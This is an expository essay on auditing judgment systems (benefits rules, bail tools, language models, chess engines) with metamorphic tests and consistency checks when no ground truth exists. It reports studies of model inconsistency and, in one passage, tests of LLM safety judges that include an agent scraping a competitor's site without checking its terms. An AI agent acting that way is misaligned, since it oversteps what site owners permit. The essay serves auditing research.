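# Testing automated judgment systems with reproducible counterexamples

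## Judgments, predictions and counterexamples

A judgment system is a computer program that applies a standard to a case and returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Benefits agencies use them to decide who qualifies for support. Courts use them when setting the terms of a defendant's release before trial, and software companies use them to pick the better of two answers to a question.

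People usually test a program by running it on cases whose correct output they already know. A record of those correct outputs is the ground truth, which Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, define as verifiable measurements about the real world against which an auditor evaluates a system. Many judgment systems have no such record. For example, there is no record of the bail decisions that judges should have made.

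Without ground truth, an auditor can still catch a system breaking a requirement, but cannot measure how often it is right. Suppose two families submit benefit applications that are identical except that one family earns less, and the system accepts the richer family and refuses the poorer one. The auditor can tell that the system has made a mistake without knowing what either family deserved.

### Prediction and judgment

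In their 2021 book *Noise*, on unwanted variation in human decisions, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate predictive judgments from evaluative ones. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* that a predictive judgment tries to come close to a true value, while an evaluative judgment has no true value to compare it with. Their example of an evaluative judgment is sentencing. A judge tries to match the sentence to the severity of the crime, and no later event will reveal the right number of years. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review notice of the book, also counts rating restaurants and weighing trade-offs between job candidates as evaluative. Such judgments apply a standard to a case, whereas predictions can be checked against later events.

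This distinction limits the book's central formula, the error equation, which splits the average squared error of a set of judgments into bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter. The book concedes that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because error presupposes a true value. *Signal failure*, Prospect's review of the book, uses this concession to question what counts as a good shot if the target has no bullseye. That is a fair objection to measuring error where no truth exists, but the judgments can still be compared with one another. If two judges sentence the same burglar to two years and nine years, their sentences differ by seven years whether or not a correct sentence exists. How large a difference counts as a failure depends on how much discretion the standard leaves to a reasonable judge.

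### Bail, where one program does both

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for American courts, combines predictions with a judgment. The *PSA Scoring App* gives a defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of failing to appear in court and one for the likelihood of a new arrest, and may add a flag for violence. It then looks up the scores in a local table, the Release Conditions Matrix, and reports a presumptive release level. The scores are predictions because they can be checked against what a released defendant does, such as whether they come to court. The release level is a judgment about how much supervision a given risk warrants.

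Local officials make that judgment when they fill in the table. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for jurisdictions that adopt the PSA, has them choose the release level for every box. Two counties can therefore attach different conditions to the same pair of scores without either being mistaken about the facts. The guide also describes a person with no criminal history who is charged with first-degree violence. The PSA gives that person very low scores, but many jurisdictions choose to advise a higher release level anyway, and no court record could prove that choice correct.

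APPR leaves detention out of the matrix because federal and state law decide who is eligible for it. However, one New Mexico court's matrix has a category for "detain or release with maximum conditions". *Failure to Appear and New Criminal Activity Outcome Measures* covers 10,775 cases from that court, and 24% of the recommendations fell into that category.

Detention also prevents the collection of evidence that could test the prediction. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. When the judge had denied bail, only 0.01% of cases ended in a failure to appear, typically because of an extreme event such as escape or death. The defendants came to court because they were in custody, so the figure doesn't show what they would have done if released.

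Anyone who trains a program on these cases has to make an assumption about the missing outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień tried five assumptions with three common types of statistical model. The assumptions ranged from every detained defendant would have appeared to none would have. The choice of assumption changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, and no one can tell from the data which assumption is right.

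Researchers can estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in court, describes how Kleinberg and colleagues did this using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Some defendants whom a strict judge jails resemble defendants whom a lenient judge releases, so the behaviour of the released group can stand in for that of the jailed group. The method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so the researchers had to simulate a range of possibilities for them. When nobody can check a prediction, an auditor is in much the same position as when auditing a judgment.

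### Three kinds of judgment system

To build a benefits rule engine, a programmer turns the law into explicit conditions. For instance, a household of three qualifies if its monthly income is below one limit and its savings are below another. The same application gets the same verdict every time. An auditor with access to the code can read the rules, but most people can't keep track of a few hundred interacting rules at once.

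To train a risk classifier, developers supply records of earlier defendants and their outcomes, and a learning procedure adjusts a statistical model until its outputs fit those records. The models in the Pennsylvania study were trained this way. Full machine learning is still rare in deployed criminal risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one example, a system at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole that combines many decision trees. The PSA is a simpler statistical tool, with nine factors whose weights appear to come from a regression, rounded so that people can add them up. Turning a probability from such a tool into a verdict again requires judgment. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as "high risk" is a normative question.

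The third kind is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A user can paste in the story of a dispute over a rental deposit and ask who was in the wrong. No one needs to have written a rule about deposits, and the standard may be just a sentence in the user's request. The same request can also produce different answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that differences in hardware and implementation can cause this even when the program is set to always choose the most likely next word. An auditor who edits the story and gets a different verdict must therefore ask whether the verdict would have changed without the edit.

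### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software testers often lacked correct answers to check outputs against long before language models existed. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right or wrong, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program without one. For example, anyone can confirm that the roads on a route planner's proposed route exist, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take as much work as solving the problem again.

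Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running the program more than once and comparing the outputs. For example, suppose a program that computes the sine function returns 0.8415 for an input of 1, and the tester has no table of sines to check it against. The sine function repeats every 2π, so sin(x) must equal sin(x + 2π). The tester runs the program again on 1 + 2π. If it returns 0.8391, the difference is too large to be rounding error, so the tester has found a fault without knowing which output is wrong, or whether both are.

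In this example, the original input, 1, is the source case, and the altered input, 1 + 2π, is the follow-up case. The requirement that links their outputs is called a relation, or a metamorphic relation in the software literature. For a judgment system, the outputs are verdicts. The deposit dispute could serve as a source case, and the same story with the two parties' names swapped throughout could be its follow-up case. The relation would require the model to blame the same role, landlord or tenant, both times. Stating such a relation formally and defending it takes more care than this sketch does.

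Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They observed that testers learned from the tests a program failed and seldom looked again at the ones it passed. They proposed building new tests from the passed ones, assuming that the program still contained a fault despite its correct-looking output.

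One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, the program correctly returns position 6. If 25 is in position 6, its neighbours 18 and 40 must be in positions 5 and 7, and those become the next two tests. The program fails both because an error in one line makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. It found 25 because the element it skipped in that search was 18.

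Chen and colleagues suggest testing the route planner by swapping the start and the destination. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance must stay the same. The check works on any such map, and nobody has to know the distance. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) finds the method economically appealing because people state a relation once, and a computer can then apply it to millions of generated cases without human labels.

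### Counterexamples and witnesses

A counterexample is one or more cases on which a system breaks a stated requirement. For the sine program, it is the pair of inputs 1 and 1 + 2π. For the benefits program, it is the pair of applications in which the poorer family loses out.

Requirements of this sort are universal claims. "Lower income never turns an approval into a refusal" covers every pair of applications that differ only in income, so a single pair that violates it proves it false, no matter how many other pairs satisfy it. Passed tests don't prove the claim true, because it also covers the pairs that nobody tested.

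The number of untried cases is usually enormous. A modest benefits form might ask ten yes-or-no questions, a household size from 1 to 10 and an annual income in whole dollars below 100,000. That allows 1,024 × 10 × 100,000 different applications, slightly over a billion. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of them at random, tests a requirement on each, and finds no failure. The auditor can then be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That is useful to know, but about a million applications could still fail. Only a test of every case, or a mathematical proof that covers them all, would establish that the requirement holds for every application.

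Passing can also be poor evidence of correctness when the relation is weak. A sine program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(x) = sin(x + 2π). A benefits program that refuses everyone never treats a poorer family worse than a richer one. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about program checkers, small programs that verify another program's output. If a checker rejects an output, the output is wrong, but an output it accepts may still be wrong.

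A counterexample is of little use to others unless they can check it. To do that, they need a witness, which is a record of the inputs, settings and outputs. A witness for the benefits pair would contain both complete applications, the version of the program, the date whose rules it applied, and the two verdicts. For a language model, it would also contain the exact wording of the request and the output of every run, including runs where nothing odd happened.

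### Human labels and group averages

A more familiar way to test a judgment system is to collect verdicts from people and count how often the system agrees with them. Unlike a counterexample, this gives a rate of agreement over ordinary cases. A company choosing between two programs will reasonably want to know which agrees with its experts more often.

However, the score is only as reliable as the labels. Prospect repeats an example from *Noise* in which two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients and agreed only half the time. A program that matched one of them on half the patients would get the same score whether it was as good as the other psychiatrist or much worse. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough inconsistency in the labels of two test collections to shift the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT,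 often by statistically significant margins.

A program can also reach high agreement without judging cases well. About 3.8% of the defendants in the Pennsylvania data failed to appear, so a program that predicted "will appear" for everybody would match the record about 96% of the time. Where the labels are past decisions, a program scores well by copying those decisions, including the mistakes.

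Auditors also compare averages across groups, such as the shares of men and women whom a program approves. This can reveal a pattern that no single case would, since each refusal may look defensible on its own. Harvey and colleagues describe such parity checks as common when ground truth is missing, along with checks that a system's outputs are repeatable. They add that neither check establishes whether the outputs measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a program that tossed a coin for each applicant would approve every group at the same rate over many cases, and one that refused everyone would be perfectly repeatable.

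Unequal averages are hard to interpret as well. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that a program flags 80% of future reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. Its error rates are identical across the groups, but 40 of the 50 people it flags in the first group will reoffend (80%), compared with 16 of the 32 it flags in the second (50%). An auditor could use the same figures to report either equal or unequal treatment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no program can satisfy every such measure of fairness at once, except in highly unusual circumstances such as equal base rates.

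A pair of cases avoids this difficulty. If two applications differ only in the applicant's recorded ethnicity and receive different verdicts, the program has violated any standard that forbids all use of ethnicity, even if the groups reoffend at different rates. But the pair tests only the field that the auditor changed. A program that ignores ethnicity but relies on a postcode correlated with it would pass, and the auditor would need another relation to catch it.

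## Stating a requirement that can be checked without the right answer

An audit starts with a requirement that someone can check from the cases and the verdicts alone. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a general form for such requirements. They wanted to find mistakes in programs whose decisions people cannot grade, such as chess engines that beat every human player. Their scheme pairs a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q on the outputs:

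P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Each x is a case, and f(x) is the system's verdict on it. Whenever the cases satisfy P, the verdicts must satisfy Q, and people must be able to check both conditions.

One of their examples is a program that forecasts football. The first question asks for the probability that Argentina will win the 2026 World Cup, and the second asks for the probability that Argentina will survive the group stage. P is the fact that no team can win the cup without surviving the group stage. Q is the requirement that the second probability be at least as high as the first. A program that answers 50% to the first question and 40% to the second has made a mistake, regardless of how Argentina plays.

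The auditor chooses P and Q so that the correct answers satisfy Q whenever the cases satisfy P. As with the sine program, a violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

Fluri and colleagues assume that every case has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it, but a bail decision may not have one. The argument still works if Q holds whenever someone applies one defensible standard to all the cases, whichever standard it is. A violation then shows that no single defensible standard produces these verdicts.

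### Types of relation

The simplest relation is invariance, which requires equivalent cases to get the same verdict. A forecaster that estimates the chance of Cavendish bananas falling below half of world exports by 2035 should give the same number when the question is reworded. A chess position also has an exact equivalent, in which the two sides swap their entire set-ups and the other side is to move. If White is to move and has a 60% chance of winning in the original position, Black should have a 60% chance in the swapped one.

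Whether an edit is harmless depends on the kind of output the system produces. Zheng and colleagues change "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and expect a program that labels reviews positive, neutral or negative to return the same label. A program that scores enthusiasm from 0 to 100 should return a higher score.

Monotonicity covers cases that differ in a known direction. If two defendants are alike except that one has a worse criminal record, that defendant must not receive the better bail verdict. A program's forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2036 must not be slower than its forecast for 2028. The relation applies only when the auditor can rank the cases. If one defendant has more adult convictions and the other has more juvenile charges, neither record is plainly worse, so any pair of verdicts passes.

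The complement relation requires the probabilities that an event will and will not happen to add up to 100%. If a program gives a 10% chance that women will hold over half of the US Senate's seats in 2035, it must give a 90% chance that they will not.

Bayes' rule links four probabilities about two events, A and B:

Pr(A | B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A)

The probability that events A and B both happen equals Pr(A | B) × Pr(B), where Pr(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens. It also equals Pr(B | A) × Pr(A), so the two products must be equal. Suppose a program gives B a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.6 if B happens. The first product is then 0.3. If the program also gives A an overall probability of 0.4, it must give B a probability of 0.75 if A happens. If it answers 0.5 instead, the second product is 0.2, and at least one of the four probabilities is wrong.

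Transitivity applies to systems that compare options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that chooses between military targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It might defend each judgment sensibly, but no set of wrongness scores can fit all three, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

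### Where relations come from

The complement relation and Bayes' rule come from logic and mathematics, so they apply to any program that states probabilities. Most other relations depend on the standard the system is supposed to follow, and the auditor has to find them in that standard.

When a system applies written rules, the auditor can start by reading them to find requirements to test. For example, if a benefit's only condition on earnings is an upper limit, a lower income should never turn an approval into a refusal. That requirement doesn't hold if the benefit also has a minimum earnings condition, so an auditor who assumed it without reading the rule would report correct refusals as errors. Auditors can derive requirements from tax law in the same way.

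Court precedent is another source of such requirements. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a rule that lawyers call *a fortiori*, under which an earlier case forces the same outcome in a new one if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won. For example, if a tenant recovered a deposit after leaving the flat clean and giving one month's notice, a tenant who left it equally clean and gave two months' notice should win too. This is a monotonicity relation that compares the system's verdict with a past human decision instead of another of the system's verdicts.

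Precedents can conflict, however. If a court decided for the plaintiff in one case but for the defendant in a second case that was stronger for the plaintiff, the *a fortiori* rule may require both outcomes in a third. An auditor therefore has to check the precedents for conflicts before using them to test a program. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) turned the rule into a consistency test in *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* and applied it to the risk scores and supervision recommendations of COMPAS, a widely used program for predicting reoffending.

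The system's own specification can also supply relations. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests language models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe under a written policy. In one case, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. Claude-Haiku labelled this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the change in label is a failure.

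In another case, GPT-5.4-mini called a borderline marketing email unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one. The policies require this change in verdict. Calling the email safe under the strict policy and unsafe under the lenient one would break a monotonicity relation.

Zheng and colleagues describe studies that use language models to propose relations from requirements, documentation and source code. An auditor still has to confirm that a correct system would always satisfy each proposed relation.

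### Strict and loose relations

A strict relation holds in every case it covers, so every violation is a real error, while a loose relation only usually holds, so a violation may not be an error. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose strict relations, accepting that they would find fewer errors. They suggest loosening the relations when errors become rare and having people check the results.

Changing the question can make a monotonicity relation much harder to dispute, even when the cases stay the same. Earlier researchers had asked people and language models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked instead whether the defendant should get bail. They reasoned that, beyond some point, an extra crime could conceivably lower the true chance of reoffending, but that granting bail because of an extra crime is plainly unfair.

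Tests based on loose relations produce more failures. Terragni reports that his group ran about 560,000 tests of 36 language relations on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The average failure rate was 18%, and one relation failed 80% of the time. He adds that the ambiguity of language makes false alarms hard to avoid, so the 18% does not measure how often the models were wrong.

The requirement that an edited story get the same verdict as the original holds less firmly for some edits than for others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They edited the stories and asked four language models who was at fault. Surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without changing the story.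 Rewriting the story from a different point of view, without the forum's slang, flipped 24.3%.

Two reviewers agreed that all 100 rewrites they sampled kept the core conflict, which supports treating the second group of flips as failures. But unlike details about the weather, a narrator's own words can convey remorse or contempt, which a reasonable judge might take into account.

Relations between numbers also need a tolerance, because tiny differences are harmless. Fluri and colleagues counted a forecast as a strong violation when it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the complement relation, the score is how far the two probabilities' sum is from 1. Answers of 50% and 60% therefore score 0.1, as do answers of 89% and 1%.

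Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, call this counter-intuitive, because a ten-point error matters more near 0% or 100%. They treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee. If the program gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

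This gives about 0.010 for a forecaster that assigns 50% to one party and 60% to its only rival, and about 0.057 for one that assigns 89% and 1%. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a violation, so the first forecaster narrowly fails.

### One bail pair from start to finish

The following pair is invented, but its fields come from the bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues. The auditor first puts into words the requirement that a worse criminal record must not get a defendant a better bail verdict.

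The auditor next defines "worse". The record has four fields: whether the charge is a misdemeanour or a felony, the number of prior convictions, the number of juvenile felony charges, and the number of juvenile misdemeanour charges. P holds if the two defendants have the same sex and age, and the second defendant's record is at least as serious as the first's in every field and more serious in at least one. For Q, the auditor ranks the answers from worst to best for the defendant: NO, UNDECIDED, YES. Q holds if the second defendant's answer ranks no higher than the first's.

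The auditor then takes a source case, adds one conviction to make the follow-up case, and asks the system about each defendant separately.

| | Source case | Follow-up case |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | Man, 24 | Man, 24 |
| Charge | Grand theft (felony) | Grand theft (felony) |
| Prior convictions | 2 | 3 |
| Juvenile felony charges | 0 | 0 |
| Juvenile misdemeanour charges | 1 | 1 |
| Should he get bail? | NO | YES |

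The pair is a counterexample because P holds (prior convictions rise from two to three and nothing else changes) but Q fails (YES ranks above NO).

A lenient judge might release both men, a strict one might release neither, and one in between might release only the man with two convictions. No reasonable judge would release only the man with three. If a system does, the auditor can run both cases again to check whether the answers vary by chance, then report a failure without deciding whether either man should get bail.

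If the auditor had also removed the juvenile charge from the follow-up case, P would not hold, and the same two answers would not show a violation. If the second answer had been UNDECIDED, the pair would count as a violation only because the auditor ranked UNDECIDED above NO. That ranking had a large effect on the published bail results.

### Chess

Fluri and colleagues first tested their scheme on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any person. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For three checks, they used 400,000 positions from master-level games. They swapped the two sides, played the only legal move in positions that had just one, or played the move Leela recommended. None of these should change the score much, except for its sign when the turn passes to the opponent.

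For the fourth check, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, so the board's orientation made no difference. They rotated and reflected each board in seven ways and recorded the largest change in score.

| Check | Positions | Score changed by more than 0.1 | Score changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
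| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The rotation check failed most often, though it also gave Leela seven chances to fail on each board. Large errors were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

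When the researchers let Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

They also tried a guided search for rotation failures. A genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest inconsistencies, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes, repeating this for up to 20 generations. Random search found changes above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the guided search found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. The guided search found small changes in about 9% of positions, compared with 15% for random search, because it selected boards with large ones. Some of the boards it found may be near copies of each other, since it builds new boards from old ones.

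Playing strength did not guarantee consistency. The researchers set up two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to play about as well as Leela, one with a neural network and one with hand-written scoring rules. After a recommended move, the score shifted by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions for the neural-network version and 1.6% for the hand-written version. The hand-written version needed far more search to play that well, and when the researchers cut its search to match the other version's, it was no longer more consistent.

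### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasting by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions, with 1,220 variants in all. The 380 consisted of 175 questions paired with their opposites, 104 questions with three paraphrases each, 50 questions about quantities that can only move in one direction over time, and 51 sets of questions for checking Bayes' rule. The researchers asked each question several times and took the median answer.

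GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on most checks. Strong violations of the complement relation fell from 52.6% to 10.9%, and strong violations of monotonicity fell from 42.0% to 16.0%. Strong violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. The researchers took this as a sign that more complex checks might keep finding errors as models improve.

However, the Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation. A Bayes score of 0.2 means a difference of 0.04, whereas a complement score of 0.2 means that the probabilities add up to 0.2 more or less than 1. The Bayes check was therefore more sensitive as well as more complex, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

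### Human rights cases and bail

The first legal experiment used a smaller language model that the researchers had trained to predict whether the facts of a case showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, which it did correctly on about 82% of test cases. The researchers took 500 cases, had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact at a time, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. For example, one fact described an applicant who was unemployed for most of the year, and its paraphrase described a petitioner without a job.

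When they paraphrased a random fact, the verdict flipped only if the model's predicted probability had been close to 50%. They then used the model's internal weights to find the fact it relied on most, and paraphrased that one. This flipped the verdict in half of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, compared with 7% of the cases where it had predicted one. An auditor who could see only the verdicts might have concluded from the random paraphrases that the model was robust.

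The bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real defendants from the COMPAS data. The researchers made ten altered versions of each record, five more serious and five less serious, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo about all of them. For 78 defendants (5%), at least one altered record moved the answer in the wrong direction.

Most of these 78 cases involved the answer UNDECIDED. Only 10 were switches between YES and NO. Three defendants gained bail with a worse record, and seven lost it with a better one. The share of defendants who could get bail by committing another crime is therefore many times smaller than the 5% figure. The researchers attribute the low failure rate to the small number of fields, which lets a model apply a simple and mostly consistent rule. They caution that such a rule may still be legally wrong.

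### Repairing one inconsistency

Fluri and colleagues tested whether correcting a model's violations of one relation would also correct its violations of others. In one version, they told the models to write out the opposite of each question and make sure the two answers summed to one. In another, they told the models to reduce each question to a short standard form and answer that. The table gives the share of strong violations.

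| Model and instructions | Complement | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

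Writing out the opposite question cut GPT-4's complement violations from 19 pairs to 5. Its paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18, and its Bayes violations from 30 to 35. Those increases are too small to show that the repair did harm, but there is no sign that it helped elsewhere. The standard form did not even reduce paraphrase violations, partly because the models did not always turn different wordings into the same question.

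Paleka and colleagues later tried a more systematic repair on GPT-4o-mini. Their program prompted the model with several related questions, calculated the consistent set of probabilities nearest to its answers by their betting measure, and returned the corrected answer. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the relations they had targeted, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. They also note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies the complement and paraphrase relations perfectly. Developers who train a system to pass a known set of relations may therefore make those relations less useful for auditing it.

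### Models from 2025 and 2026

The simplest probability checks now catch fewer errors in leading models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When asked for the probability of each possible explanation of some evidence, the models gave answers that summed to almost exactly one in nearly every case.

Potash then tested a harder relation, the law of total probability. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a factory will close, and the model has to judge from one paper's track record whether that paper is careful or careless. The correct chance that the paper is careful is 0.258. The factory's chance of closing is 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's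 direct answer with the one its other answers implied.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own implied answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was several times less consistent. Potash also compared the models' answers with the correct probabilities, which he knew, and found that larger inconsistencies went with larger errors in every model. Checking consistency can therefore help an auditor find unreliable answers even when no one knows the correct ones.

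Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Their measure of inconsistency is the smallest number such that changing each answer by at most that number can make the whole set consistent. Here it is 0.0111, a third of the gap, because the correction can be shared among three answers. The average for each model ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

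GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency also depended on how the questions were asked. It almost vanished when the model answered all 14 questions about a stock in one conversation. It grew, in some cases tenfold, when the questions were asked separately with an irrelevant note added, such as a user's uninformed guess of 70%. An auditor should therefore ask questions the way users will.

Results on transitivity vary by subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 out of 1 on economic choices, so preference cycles were rare. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests repeated choices against a stricter relation. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this relation on every dataset, more often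 than random variation around a single ranking could explain. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found preference cycles when GPT-4-Turbo graded text.

Wasson and colleagues found much weaker structure in moral choices. They gave five models pairs of short stories about moral violations, such as cruelty or disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, making 60 sets in total. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of these sets, but it followed that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or changed how the choices broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better in ordinary use.

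When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking. Those models' averaged rankings generally matched none of their rankings from the individual sets. An auditor who averages verdicts before testing a relation can therefore miss real violations.

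## Deciding what counts as a failure when several verdicts are defensible

Two contradictory scores for a chess position cannot both be right, because perfect play from any position leads to one result. It is harder to say whether two conflicting bail verdicts can both be right, because people disagree about what makes a bail verdict correct. There may be one right answer that nobody can confirm, there may be several acceptable answers, or the right answer may be whatever the official in charge decides. What a counterexample proves depends on which of these is true. Legal philosophers have debated these possibilities mainly for hard cases, where no statute or earlier decision clearly settles the dispute.

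### One right answer that nobody can confirm

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have a right answer. One of his reasons, according to *Dworkin, Hart and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective*, was that lawyers argue and judges reason as if a single right answer existed, even when the profession is deeply divided over what it is. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he also appealed to the judge's duty to determine which side has the stronger legal argument, a duty he thought applied even in hard cases.

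Dworkin imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, who has ample time to study the law and work out the principles that show it in its best light. An article in the legal journal Hearsay explains that Hercules would always reach the right answer, which ordinary judges may miss. Testers can't score a program against his answers, because Hercules is imaginary.

If Dworkin is right that even hard legal cases have one right answer, a bail program's verdicts can be right or wrong, as a football forecaster's predictions can. Suppose an auditor has shown that Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would never treat a defendant better because of a worse record. If two defendants differ only in their records and the program treats the one with the worse record better, it has given at least one of them the wrong verdict.

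### Several acceptable answers

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that the law leaves some questions open. In *VII. Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule decided that a quiet park was worth the loss to motorists. They never considered whether it was worth the loss to children, so studying the rule more closely will not settle the question. Hart concludes that the official who decides the case has to make a choice.

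Dworkin would reply that judges in such cases claim to be discovering what the law already requires, and that they are not pretending. Hart accepts that English courts often talk this way, but he thinks it hides their part in making law.

Hart thinks an official's discretion has limits. His example is a law requiring an industry to charge a "fair rate". An extortionate rate is plainly unfair, and so is one too low to keep a company in business. Between these extremes, Hart sees reasonable compromises but no uniquely correct rate. Those compromises make up the acceptable set, which contains every verdict a competent judge could reasonably give.

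A verdict outside the acceptable set is a failure by itself. If a program recommends the strictest supervision for someone with no record who is accused of stealing a sandwich, the auditor can call that a failure without comparing it to another case. But two verdicts that are each acceptable alone can still be a failure if they can't be defended together.

### A bail pair with two acceptable verdicts

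Suppose a court has four release levels, from 1 (no conditions) to 4 (electronic monitoring). Adams has missed one court date and Brown has missed two, but their records are otherwise identical. Judges could reasonably give Adams level 1, 2 or 3, and Brown level 2, 3 or 4. The program puts Adams on level 3 and Brown on level 2.

| | Brown gets 2 | Brown gets 3 | Brown gets 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adams gets 1** | Right order | Right order | Right order |
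| **Adams gets 2** | Equal | Right order | Right order |
| **Adams gets 3** | Perverse | Equal | Right order |

An auditor who checked each defendant separately would accept all nine combinations. However, a judge who thinks one missed date calls for level 3 must think two missed dates call for at least level 3. A judge who gives Brown level 2 must give Adams level 2 or lower. No single defensible standard allows both of the program's verdicts, even though each verdict fits some defensible standard.

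This can be put in symbols. Let S be the set of defensible standards, and let s(x) be the verdict that standard s gives to case x. The acceptable set for x contains s(x) for every s in S. The acceptable pairs for cases x and y are

{(s(x), s(y)) : s ∈ S}

Because the same s appears in both places, some pairs of verdicts may be unacceptable even though each verdict is acceptable individually. A relation between cases describes some of these unacceptable pairs.

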